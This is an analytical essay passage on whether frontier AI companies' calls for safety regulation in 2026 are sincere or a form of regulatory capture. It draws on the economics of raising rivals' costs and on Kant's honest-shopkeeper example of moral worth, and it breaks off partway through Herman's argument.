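# Mixed motives and the moral worth of AI safety advocacy that also serves commercial interest

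## What AI companies have asked for and what they are accused of wanting

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments, companies and the public to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some of its most prominent advocates run frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) both warn that systems like their own could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control, and both ask governments for binding rules. Critics answer that such rules would burden smaller competitors more heavily, and that the warnings make the companies look both powerful and responsible. The dispute involves the economics of regulation and an old question in moral philosophy about how much it matters why somebody does the right thing.

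Both sides stated their case on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a US law with five principles. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it in-house or selling it. A government agency or government-approved auditor would test models and could stop an unacceptable one. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. After a large jump in capability, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor. A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety standards before its training or release went ahead. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that Amodei meant these principles for companies at or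 near the frontier.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a shorter memo the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*. They asked for limits on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence, and for proof of adequate safeguards before any laboratory crosses the next capability threshold. These limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Altman conceded in a post, which NDTV Profit reprinted in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that this was "not a natural position" for him to be excited about.

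David Sacks replied within the day. He is a venture capitalist who served as the White House's "AI czar" and now co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. He argued that startups, unlike big laboratories, cannot absorb the fixed cost of compliance.

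### The requests since 2023

Altman made an early and widely noticed request for regulation when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he earned enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI.

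People on both sides have since quoted that remark. Someone without shares does not grow richer when the share price rises, so Altman had removed one reason to suspect his motives. But OpenAI still had a commercial interest, having taken billions of dollars from Microsoft by then, and the head of a growing company gains influence whether or not he owns any of it.

By 2025 the companies were backing new state transparency laws, which were much milder than a licensing requirement. These laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 in early 2026. He attributes the laws' modesty to how little was known at the time. Anthropic expected grave risks but could not say what form they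 would take, and a detailed law written too soon might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real danger.

Amodei asked for much more in the same essay. He attributed the change to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security flaws had, in his view, settled the argument over whether the risks were real. He proposed regulation patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a threshold of computing power would undergo mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

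OpenAI followed on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that OpenAI wanted mandatory national requirements, scaled to capability. He said OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois bill, but not when that support began. He also endorsed four more Californian bills and admitted that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them. He attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities, though a less charitable reader could attribute it to the approaching election.

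Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the first of two essays on pace, arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Altman agreed within hours. The leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but at the start of December VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. The outlook for legislation had still improved. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats, many of them keener on regulation than the president is, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

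### The share listings

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, eleven days before the second essay. It sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News called the largest initial public offering in history (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares opened at $111.50, and for a while that day the company's market value exceeded $2 trillion. At the offer price it was worth about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times (*Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Amodei and six co-founders together own about a tenth of the company, a stake that The Korea Times valued at nearly $150 billion at the offer price (*Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

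So Amodei cannot say what Altman said to Senator Kennedy. But the size of a shareholder's stake doesn't show whether he would benefit from a particular rule. A large shareholder gains from a rule that hampers competitors and loses from one that delays the company's own products. The waiting period in Amodei's plan would delay Anthropic's products at least some of the time.

OpenAI has not gone public. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety and alignment work (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes him as calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". On 4 November, Brockman said he thought the company would probably be ready in 2027, according to Reuters, cited in *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (UA.News). OpenAI therefore still has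 a listing to prepare for, and investors to court in the meantime.

### The accusation and the companies' answer

Sacks had been making his charge for a year and a half. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) is partisan, but it collects his own words. On a podcast in May 2025 he accepted that job losses and a loss of human control were legitimate concerns. He objected to the intensity of Anthropic's warnings, for which he saw no evidence, and he suspected "an agenda". In October 2025 he described that agenda as a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he predicted that a federal testing body would become a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences, and that China would win the race while American models waited to be tested.

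Other critics, several of whom want more regulation, add that the companies asking for the rules lead the market, can afford evaluators and auditors that a newcomer may not be able to, and would keep some control over their own oversight. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Conrad Stosz, former head of the federal centre that tests AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that centre and were promising to choose their own evaluators. His remarks appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, where Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, also describes safety as the reason the leading firms give for building "a wall or a moat" around themselves. In the same article, Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI,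 says that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already under way, such as the use of AI in war.

If Amodei and Altman believe that development is too fast, they can slow down now, without any law. Sacks put this to them in September, as Bolt (2026) recounts in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. It is probably the most awkward part of the charge, since it compares what the companies say with what they do and needs no theory about hidden intentions.

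In response, an Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years. Those calls began long before it had shares to sell to the public. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to a pause in training its most advanced models, and Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came at a "real competitive cost". Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he reports a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Lehane wants the rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories and exempt small developers.

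When asked why they do not simply slow down, the companies reply that a laboratory that slows down alone falls behind the others. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that caution does not put a company at a disadvantage. Amodei says that only a law can ensure "universal compliance". This is a respectable argument and one familiar to economists, since each competitor may prefer that all slow down and still refuse to go first. But both companies have shown by their own pauses that some slowing is possible without a law, so their dispute with Sacks is about how much they could bear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic closely, does not fully accept its claim of sacrifice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he finds that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not.

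Some politicians think the companies ask for too little. Representative Greg Casar responded to the second essay by promoting a bill he drafted with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). His complaint does not depend on anyone at Anthropic having a financial stake in the company.

The critics have good grounds for saying that the companies could profit from the rules they ask for, but those grounds don't show that the companies ask for the rules *in order to* profit. Examining that further claim requires some vocabulary.

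### Motives and moral worth

A **motive** is the consideration that moves an agent to act, as distinct from a benefit the agent merely foresees. Suppose a man takes his dog out in the rain because the dog needs to go. He knows the walk will be good for his heart, but that played no part in his decision, and he would have gone anyway. Similarly, an executive can ask for a rule that she knows would hurt a competitor, but do so for another reason. She can also ask for it because it would hurt the competitor, and the two cases may look the same from the outside.

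People often act from **mixed motives**, meaning two or more motives of different kinds behind one act. For example, a man might visit his rich aunt in hospital both because he is fond of her and because he wants to stay in her will. The term leaves open how the motives combine. He might need both to make the visit, or either might be enough on its own.

In that last case his visit is an **overdetermined act**, one for which the agent had at least two motives, each strong enough to produce it alone. Suppose a driver brakes at a red light as a child steps off the kerb, having also just noticed a police car behind her. She would have braked for the child without the police car, and for the red light with the police car there but no child. This one stop tells us little about what sort of driver she is. It is similarly hard to judge a company's motives when it has both safety and commercial reasons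 to support the same law.

**Moral worth** is the credit an agent earns for doing the right thing, as distinct from the rightness of the act. Two people each find a wallet and hand it in with the cash untouched, one because the money belongs to somebody else and the other because he has spotted a camera over the door. Both did the right thing, and the owner is equally well off. Most people would still think the first finder deserves credit that the second doesn't.

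### Credit, evidence and value

The argument over Anthropic and OpenAI involves three questions, and people often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three. The first is whether a company deserves moral credit for its advocacy (*credit*). The second is whether its warning is good evidence that the danger is real (*evidence*). The third is whether the advocacy itself is right and useful, whatever the motives behind it (*value*).

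An invented company, Halden, shows how the answers can differ. Halden makes gas boilers, and its engineers have designed a valve that shuts a boiler down when carbon monoxide builds up. No competitor has one ready. Halden's directors lobby for a law requiring such a valve in every new boiler, and they warn the public that boilers without it kill people. The warning is true. About thirty people die this way each year, and the valve would save nearly all of them at a small cost per boiler. But the directors want two years of sales without competition and do not care about the deaths. They would have kept quiet if they had expected no sales from the law.

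On credit, Halden gets nothing. Its directors did a right thing, and no concern for what made it right moved them to do it. On value, the answer is just as plain and goes the other way. The law is good and the lobbying helps to pass it, and the people who would otherwise have died have no reason to care what the directors were thinking. (Whether two years without competition is too high a price is a fair question, but it is a question about the law and its effects.)

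A true warning is not always good evidence that the danger is real. If a listener knows that Halden would have issued the same warning even if its competitors' boilers had been perfectly safe, the fact that Halden issued it gives her little reason to believe it. But if the directors had published their engineers' measurements and any laboratory could repeat the tests, the measurements would support the warning however greedy the directors were.

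Changing the story can change the answers about value and credit separately. If the directors were sincerely horrified by carbon monoxide and everything else stayed the same, they would deserve more credit, but the law would save exactly as many lives. If they were sincere but the valve had a flaw that started fires, their advocacy would do harm. Strictly, they would also earn no moral worth, since moral worth is credit for doing the *right* thing, though one might still call them well-meaning. The two questions are therefore separate but not wholly independent, because an answer about value can settle the question of credit, but not the reverse.

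The people in this dispute often move between these questions. When Sacks says that fixed costs will crush small developers, he is talking about value, and he could be right even if Amodei's motives were pure. He turns to motive when he speaks of an agenda. Karpf separates the two more carefully. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry police itself. VandeHei and Allen address the question about evidence when they end their column by suggesting that perhaps the companies deserve to be believed. Amodei's reply that Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission offers a reason to think better of the company's motives, and perhaps to take its warnings more seriously. But it doesn't help a startup covered by the law, which would face the same compliance costs whatever Amodei's motives.

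## How a safety rule can profit the company that asks for it

Halden's directors wanted a valve law because no competitor had a valve to sell. A frontier developer's source of profit is harder to see, because Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for rules that would require them to pay for audits and sometimes hold back their own models. Economists have been explaining since the 1970s why a company might welcome such rules.

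### Stigler, bootleggers and Baptists

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that companies benefit from the government's power to coerce, which they lack themselves. He thought industries often ask for rules instead of money because money would attract new companies that would take a share. American oil refiners, for example, had import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners just as well, except that they would have had to split it with every new refinery. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep competitors out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since it was created in 1938.

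Stigler also tested the idea on truck weight limits, which every American state had by the early 1930s. Railways had reason to want low limits because they were losing short-haul freight to trucks. He found higher limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long (so trucks competed less with trains) and where roads were good. These factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern looks like a contest between farmers and railways, although states with bad roads may have set lower limits simply to prevent further damage.

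Stigler concluded that, "as a rule", an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. People now attach the phrase "regulatory capture" to his article, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used it. A retrospective in ProMarket lists his conclusion first among the article's weaknesses, as an overclaim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that a rule can make people safer and still favour large companies. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer and drove many of the smaller ones out of business. Drug makers must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective. A big firm can pay for the trials more easily than a small one, but one can accept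 that and still want medicines tested.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules find support. Yandle joined a White House economic council in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics, and he met industry representatives who feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. His example is a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. The public gets the impression that the law serves only the public interest. Yandle thought these alliances do best when they can appeal to a widespread public worry. AI is now such a worry, as alcohol once was.

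In Yandle's story the bootleggers and the Baptists are different people. Sacks in effect accuses Anthropic of being a bootlegger posing as a Baptist, but a company with mixed motives could be both, as DuPont may have been over ozone-destroying chemicals and Philip Morris over tobacco. We also can't judge whether the Baptists are right about drink from the fact that bootleggers profit.

### When raising rivals' costs pays

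Higher costs normally hurt a company, but it can still profit if its competitors' costs rise more, because it can then charge more or take some of their customers. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this pays. They thought raising a competitor's costs was a more credible threat than cutting prices to ruin it, because it can pay immediately, even if the competitor survives. Cutting prices means losing money now in the hope of making it back later. One method they name is government regulation, such as a compulsory product standard that shuts out competitors while costing the largest firm almost nothing. A requirement that applies to the whole industry can also hurt some firms more than others. In American mining, an industry-wide wage agreement hurt small firms most because they relied more on labour.

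Their model has one large company and many small ones that accept the going price. Suppose a rule raises the small companies' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, by ΔMC. They produce less, and the large company can sell as much as before at a price higher by

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × η))

Here σ is the large company's market share, ε is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and η is the percentage by which the small companies expand production for the same rise. The large company profits from the rule if Δp is greater than the increase in its own average cost. If it has half the market, ε is 1 and η is 2, then Δp is half of ΔMC. A rule that adds $2 a unit to the small companies' costs would then let the large company charge $1 more per unit, and it would profit if its own average cost rose by less than $1.

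But if customers readily go elsewhere when the price rises, ε is large and the formula gives a Δp close to zero. An AI company therefore can't expect to gain much from burdening its domestic competitors if its customers can switch to a free model from a country where the law doesn't apply.

### An audit at $20 million a year

Suppose a law makes AI companies pay for an annual safety audit that costs $20 million whatever the company's size. Lawmakers can exempt companies with revenue under $500 million.

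| Company's yearly revenue | Audit as a share of revenue | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |

This is Sacks's fixed-cost argument, and the middle column shows why people find it persuasive. But unequal burdens alone don't earn the largest company anything. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that Salop and Scheffman's model deals with variable costs, which grow with output. An audit fee is fixed, so it adds nothing to the cost of serving one more customer, and a competitor that pays it and stays in business has no new reason to raise its prices. In that case, the $40 billion company has spent $20 million and got nothing back. It gains only if the fee makes a competitor close, cut back its plans or never start.

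Say that the $600 million competitor was making a profit of $15 million. The audit turns this into a loss of $5 million and the company closes, leaving its customers with $600 million to spend elsewhere. If the largest company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $50 million of new sales to recover its own audit fee, or a twelfth of what the competitor used to sell. If it wins a quarter of those sales, it makes $60 million and is $40 million better off. But if the competitor had been earning $100 million, it would have paid up and carried on. In general, asking for the audit is profitable when

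sales that competitors lose × share the proposer wins × its profit margin > the proposer's own cost

Very small competitors matter only when there are many of them. If one company with $100 million in revenue closes, the proposer has to win half its sales to break even. If ten close, it has to win only a twentieth of their combined sales. With the exemption, none of them pays, so the proposer gains nothing from them and gives each a $20 million advantage over itself.

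But under this exemption, a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue goes from owing nothing to owing 4% of its revenue, at about the size where it starts to worry the market leader. Lawmakers could make this jump less abrupt by phasing the charge in.

### Thresholds and audits in the real proposals

Amodei's June proposal has an exemption of this kind. The proposal covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had already defended this approach in October 2025. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he replied to Sacks that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem".

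Sacks doesn't think the thresholds protect them. On 30 November he objected that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the computing power behind the leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes him as saying that the line has the effect of "sweeping in as many smaller models and companies as possible". He added that a startup might "presumably" take on the whole burden by fine-tuning an open-weight model of that size. (An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its numerical parameters so that others can run it, and fine-tuning means training it further for a particular use.)

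This misdescribes how the June proposal treats startups. The proposal doesn't cover a company that earns $100 million and spends modestly on research, however much computing power went into its model. Sacks also says that Anthropic's lobbyists are pushing for the low threshold in Congress. If they are asking for the computing test without the revenue test, his complaint is justified, but the published proposal contains both.

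Sacks has a better argument about mid-sized companies. A company that earns $600 million from models far behind the frontier would have to comply. So would a new laboratory with no sales and a research budget just over $1 billion, and a $20 million audit would take about 2% of that budget. Raising the compute threshold to 10²⁷ operations would exempt many such companies while still covering the leaders. Stigler would have been less surprised than Sacks by the exemption for the smallest companies, because he found that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

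Real audits may cost much more than $20 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, a third of the revenue of a company that brings in $600 million. A law that made such audits standard would be a serious barrier for a company that size, although so far Anthropic is the one that has taken on the expense.

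Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) favors product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products cause. Liability grows with that harm, whereas an audit costs the same however few people use the product. If an approval process replaced liability, as Sacks fears, the largest sellers would swap a large, uncertain bill for a small, predictable one. They would lose most of that gain if they still faced liability as well.

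A company can also gain from having friendly auditors. Critics usually point to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative traces part of its funding to Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes further, claiming that Anthropic and its circle control the institutions a safety law would rely on. These links fall far short of establishing that, but they are a good reason to let a public agency pick the evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea.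 Such a body could give the industry more control over its auditors.

Ramzanali and Lenhart also report that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the restriction lasted some weeks, until informal negotiations ended it. A company that has been through this might well prefer a statute that specifies when the government can block a model and how to appeal. The company would benefit from that predictability even if the statute did not hurt its competitors.

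### Open-weight models

The fixed-cost argument hardly matters for Meta, which has published open-weight models. Townhall puts its profit last year at more than $60 billion, so Meta could pay for any plausible audit. But although a government can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Lawmakers who rely on reversing bad releases therefore have to regulate open-weight models more strictly before release, or accept that they can't reverse those releases.

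Companies that sell access to closed models would profit from such strictness. Stigler observed that industries try to suppress substitutes for what they sell, as butter makers did with margarine, and a free model is a close substitute for a paid one. Townhall estimates that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and argues that only Washington could keep the gap open. Yet the safety reason is also sound, because nobody can repair a dangerous model once its developer has released it openly. The American Conservative notes that Amodei doesn't mention open models in his September essay, so at that point the critics were inferring the commercial gain from his plan as a whole. The size of that gain would depend on how much risk a regulator allows before blocking a model's publication.

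### The waiting period

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is harder to judge. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* carries Amodei's wording, under which the wait would apply to a frontier model with significantly higher capabilities and a qualified agency could extend it considerably. Whether this burdens the leading company most or protects its lead depends on what those capabilities would be compared with.

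Suppose a law makes companies wait 90 days before using a model that is a large jump to develop its successor. Company A finishes a powerful model on 1 January, and company B finishes an equally good one on 1 April. If the law compares each model with the same company's previous one, both models are large jumps and both companies must wait. A can use its model to develop a successor from 1 April and B from 30 June. Both are delayed by three months, so A keeps its three-month lead. If the law instead compares each model with the best in the industry, B's model doesn't count as a jump because A's is already as good. B can then use its model from 1 April, the same day as A, so A loses its lead.

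A rule of the latter kind would set the leader back. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so one wait could use up most of a lead. Anthropic's voluntary wait lasts 14 days, exempts safety work and applies to a new model that "advances the frontier", a phrase that could fit either kind of rule.

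The wait could benefit every company even if it burdened them all equally. The proposal restricts research but leaves a company free to sell its new model during those 90 days. Since successors would arrive later, each expensive model would have longer to earn its money back. Salop and Scheffman showed that when newcomers can't easily enter an industry, a cost that falls on everyone equally can raise the industry's profits. Sacks's word "cartel" makes economic sense for this reason, and would do so even if the leader gained nothing on its closest competitor.

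One could design a rule that plainly hurts the leading company. In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested that the laboratory with the best model should let everyone else use it for frontier research but not do so itself (quoted in Willison, 2026). The frontier would then stand still until somebody caught up. Howard complained that Anthropic had done the opposite, using its best model for its own research while obstructing others who tried. He doesn't want a slowdown himself, but was describing what a company should do if it says it wants one. Amodei's plan would at least bind Anthropic along with its competitors, but it doesn't offer them Anthropic's best model.

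It isn't even certain who the leader is. Karpf thought in September that Anthropic was winning. By late November Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about six weeks, and it says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. OhmyNews takes this as a sign that Amodei wants to slow down a competitor that is catching up. If Google has already overtaken Anthropic, a wait that protects the leader would protect Google. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) worries instead that the plan requires far too little. He believes that making the risk very small would take *years* of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If he is right, even a 90-day wait is an easy substitute for what safety requires, and an industry could welcome it for that reason.

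### Gains that need the danger to be real

A company could make all the profits described so far, from closed competitors to a longer life for each model, even if advanced AI were perfectly harmless, as long as lawmakers believed otherwise. A company can also profit by avoiding a disaster that would ruin it, but only if the danger is real.

Suppose that a catastrophe caused by anyone's AI would wipe out the $1.5 trillion at which the share offer valued Anthropic. A rule that lowered the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by one in 10,000 would be worth $150 million a year to the shareholders, more than seven times the cost of a $20 million audit. They would break even if the rule lowered the chance by about one in 75,000. They would also want the rule to cover competitors, since a competitor's disaster could ruin them too. So a selfish company can want to bind its competitors without wanting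 to hurt them. But if there is no danger of catastrophe, the rule can't reduce it, and the shareholders don't gain in this way.

Sacks himself describes a version of this gain. In the September post that Bolt reproduces, he told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic". He wrote that they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers wanted reliable models anyway. This is a fair point about their motives, but it is hard to reconcile with his other claim, that the warnings are fear-mongering, because liability for a cyberattack is a reason to slow down only if the attack could happen.

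A safety rule can also benefit a company by preventing a public backlash. Clark told Sacks that he wanted to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he believed nuclear power had faced. An early, moderate law might spare the industry a harsh one later. Since a false alarm could cause a backlash just as an accident could, the company can gain from such a law whether or not the public is right to be afraid.

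A company doesn't need a real danger to profit from publicity either, because a reputation for care would still attract customers who wrongly believed that AI was dangerous. Amodei says openly that a reputation for responsible practice helps Anthropic to recruit, and that it sometimes works on customers and the media too. He calls the result a "Race to the Top" because other companies copy the practices that attract people. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports a less flattering description of the same commercial advantage from the commentator Liron Shapira, who says that the company benefits from framing safety as a problem.

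The evidence that Amodei's second essay benefited Anthropic's investors is weak. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it was published, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical blog Tech Trenches, gives two reasons for caution. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, and Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in training its next model in the listing documents it filed on 26 October. Anthropic also warned investors in those documents that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors and reduce its revenue. EconoTimes reports that the brokerage Wedbush expected little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or costs. At most, this evidence suggests that the essay didn't frighten shareholders.

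### What studies of capture have found

Researchers who have looked for industry influence over AI policy have mostly found pressure for looser rules, whereas the critics' theory is that AI companies influence government to get strict ones.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts on American AI policy what regulatory capture would look like, which companies were trying to influence policy and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 named advocacy and 10 named the capture of academic research. The study records what a small group of experts believed before the companies made their current proposals, and it didn't measure whether any law had changed.

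Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common types involved shaping public discussion, and breaking or stretching existing law, such as copyright and antitrust. The most frequent arguments accompanying these efforts were against regulation, namely that it stifles innovation, is red tape and conflicts with the national interest. These counts depend on what journalists choose to cover and how the researchers define capture, so they don't show what share of all lobbying aims at weaker rules.

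Sacks uses all of them, including the warning about China. That doesn't make him wrong, and his point about fixed costs is partly right. But companies also save money by avoiding regulation, so anyone who distrusts Anthropic's case for rules because Anthropic might profit should be equally wary of warnings about red tape from a company that would rather not pay for audits.

Anthropic could be an exception to these findings. The experts' worry about rules that stress some goals over others fits Shoker's complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. A company can also weaken regulation by getting Congress to pass a mild law that overrides stricter state laws. In his June proposal, Amodei opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the one he describes.

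The capture theory has most difficulty explaining the behavior of the other large companies. If transparency laws were a cheap way to burden small competitors, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have afforded to comply as easily as Anthropic and should have wanted the laws just as much. Yet The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support California's SB 53 in 2025, and that OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it". The other companies either overlooked an easy profit or expected the law to cost them more than it would earn them.

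## Why Kant's honest shopkeeper earns no moral credit

Halden's directors got no credit for their valve law, but it is hard to say exactly what they lacked. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the example of a shopkeeper who never cheats anyone because cheating would be bad for trade.

### The shopkeeper and the sympathetic helper

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a merchant who has a duty not to overcharge inexperienced customers (4:397 in the standard German edition). Where there is a lot of trade, a prudent merchant doesn't overcharge them anyway. He keeps one fixed price, "so that a child buys just as cheaply from him as anyone else". His customers are served honestly, but Kant thinks this is not enough to make us believe that he acted from duty or from principles of honesty, because "his advantage required it". Nor should we assume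 that he charged everyone the same price out of love for his customers. Kant concludes that he acted only for his own benefit.

That conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because a merchant in the same busy street could keep a fixed price on principle and still profit from it. It is best to take it as part of the example that Kant's merchant charges fairly only because it pays.

The shopkeeper acts **in conformity with duty**, meaning he does what duty requires, whatever his reason. Someone acts **from duty** if he does what duty requires *because* duty requires it, like a neighbour who charges the same price because he thinks it wrong to overcharge a child. Kant gives moral worth only to acts done from duty. He finds that worth in the agent's maxim, the principle on which the agent acts, and not in the results, so the shopkeeper couldn't earn moral credit by opening more shops and treating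 more children fairly.

Kant considers sympathy separately, on the next page (4:398). Some people help others with no thought of vanity or advantage, simply because they enjoy making others happy. Kant says their help is right and amiable but has no true moral worth. He compares their motive to the love of honour, which deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem" when it happens to serve the common good. He then imagines one of these people so overcome by grief that the suffering of others no longer moves him. If this man helps anyway, solely from duty, his act has moral worth for the first time.

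Many readers accept what Kant says about the merchant but resist what he says about the helper. They can consistently do both, because the merchant wants his customers' money, while the helper wants other people to be happy.

In Kant's view, the merchant has done his duty, and a child who paid the fair price has no complaint against him. Kant withholds esteem from the merchant but doesn't blame him for making money. John Stuart Mill, who disagreed with Kant about much else, also held that the motive doesn't affect whether an act is right. The merchant lacks only moral credit, and philosophers have explained why in two main ways.

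### Herman's explanation: he did right by accident

Kant gives his own reason early in the *Groundwork*. When an act conforms to the moral law but isn't done for the law's sake, the conformity is "only contingent and precarious", because a motive that isn't moral will sometimes produce right acts but more often wrong ones. This is doubtful as a claim about how often merchants cheat, since competition and the fear of a bad reputation could keep greedy merchants honest for decades.

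Barbara Herman's paper *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981) has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on how often merchants cheat. In passages that appear in *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good*, she allows that other motives may lead to right acts as regularly as anyone likes. The trouble is that those acts come from a "fortuitous alignment of motives and circumstances". Applied to the shopkeeper, her argument runs as follows:

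1. A right act has moral worth only if, given the agent's motive, it is no accident that the act is right.
2. It is no accident only if the motive gives the agent an interest in whether the act is right.
3. The shopkeeper's motive is profit, which gives him no such interest. It leads him to the fair price only because the fair price happens to be the profitable one.
4. So it is an accident that he does right, and his act has no moral worth.

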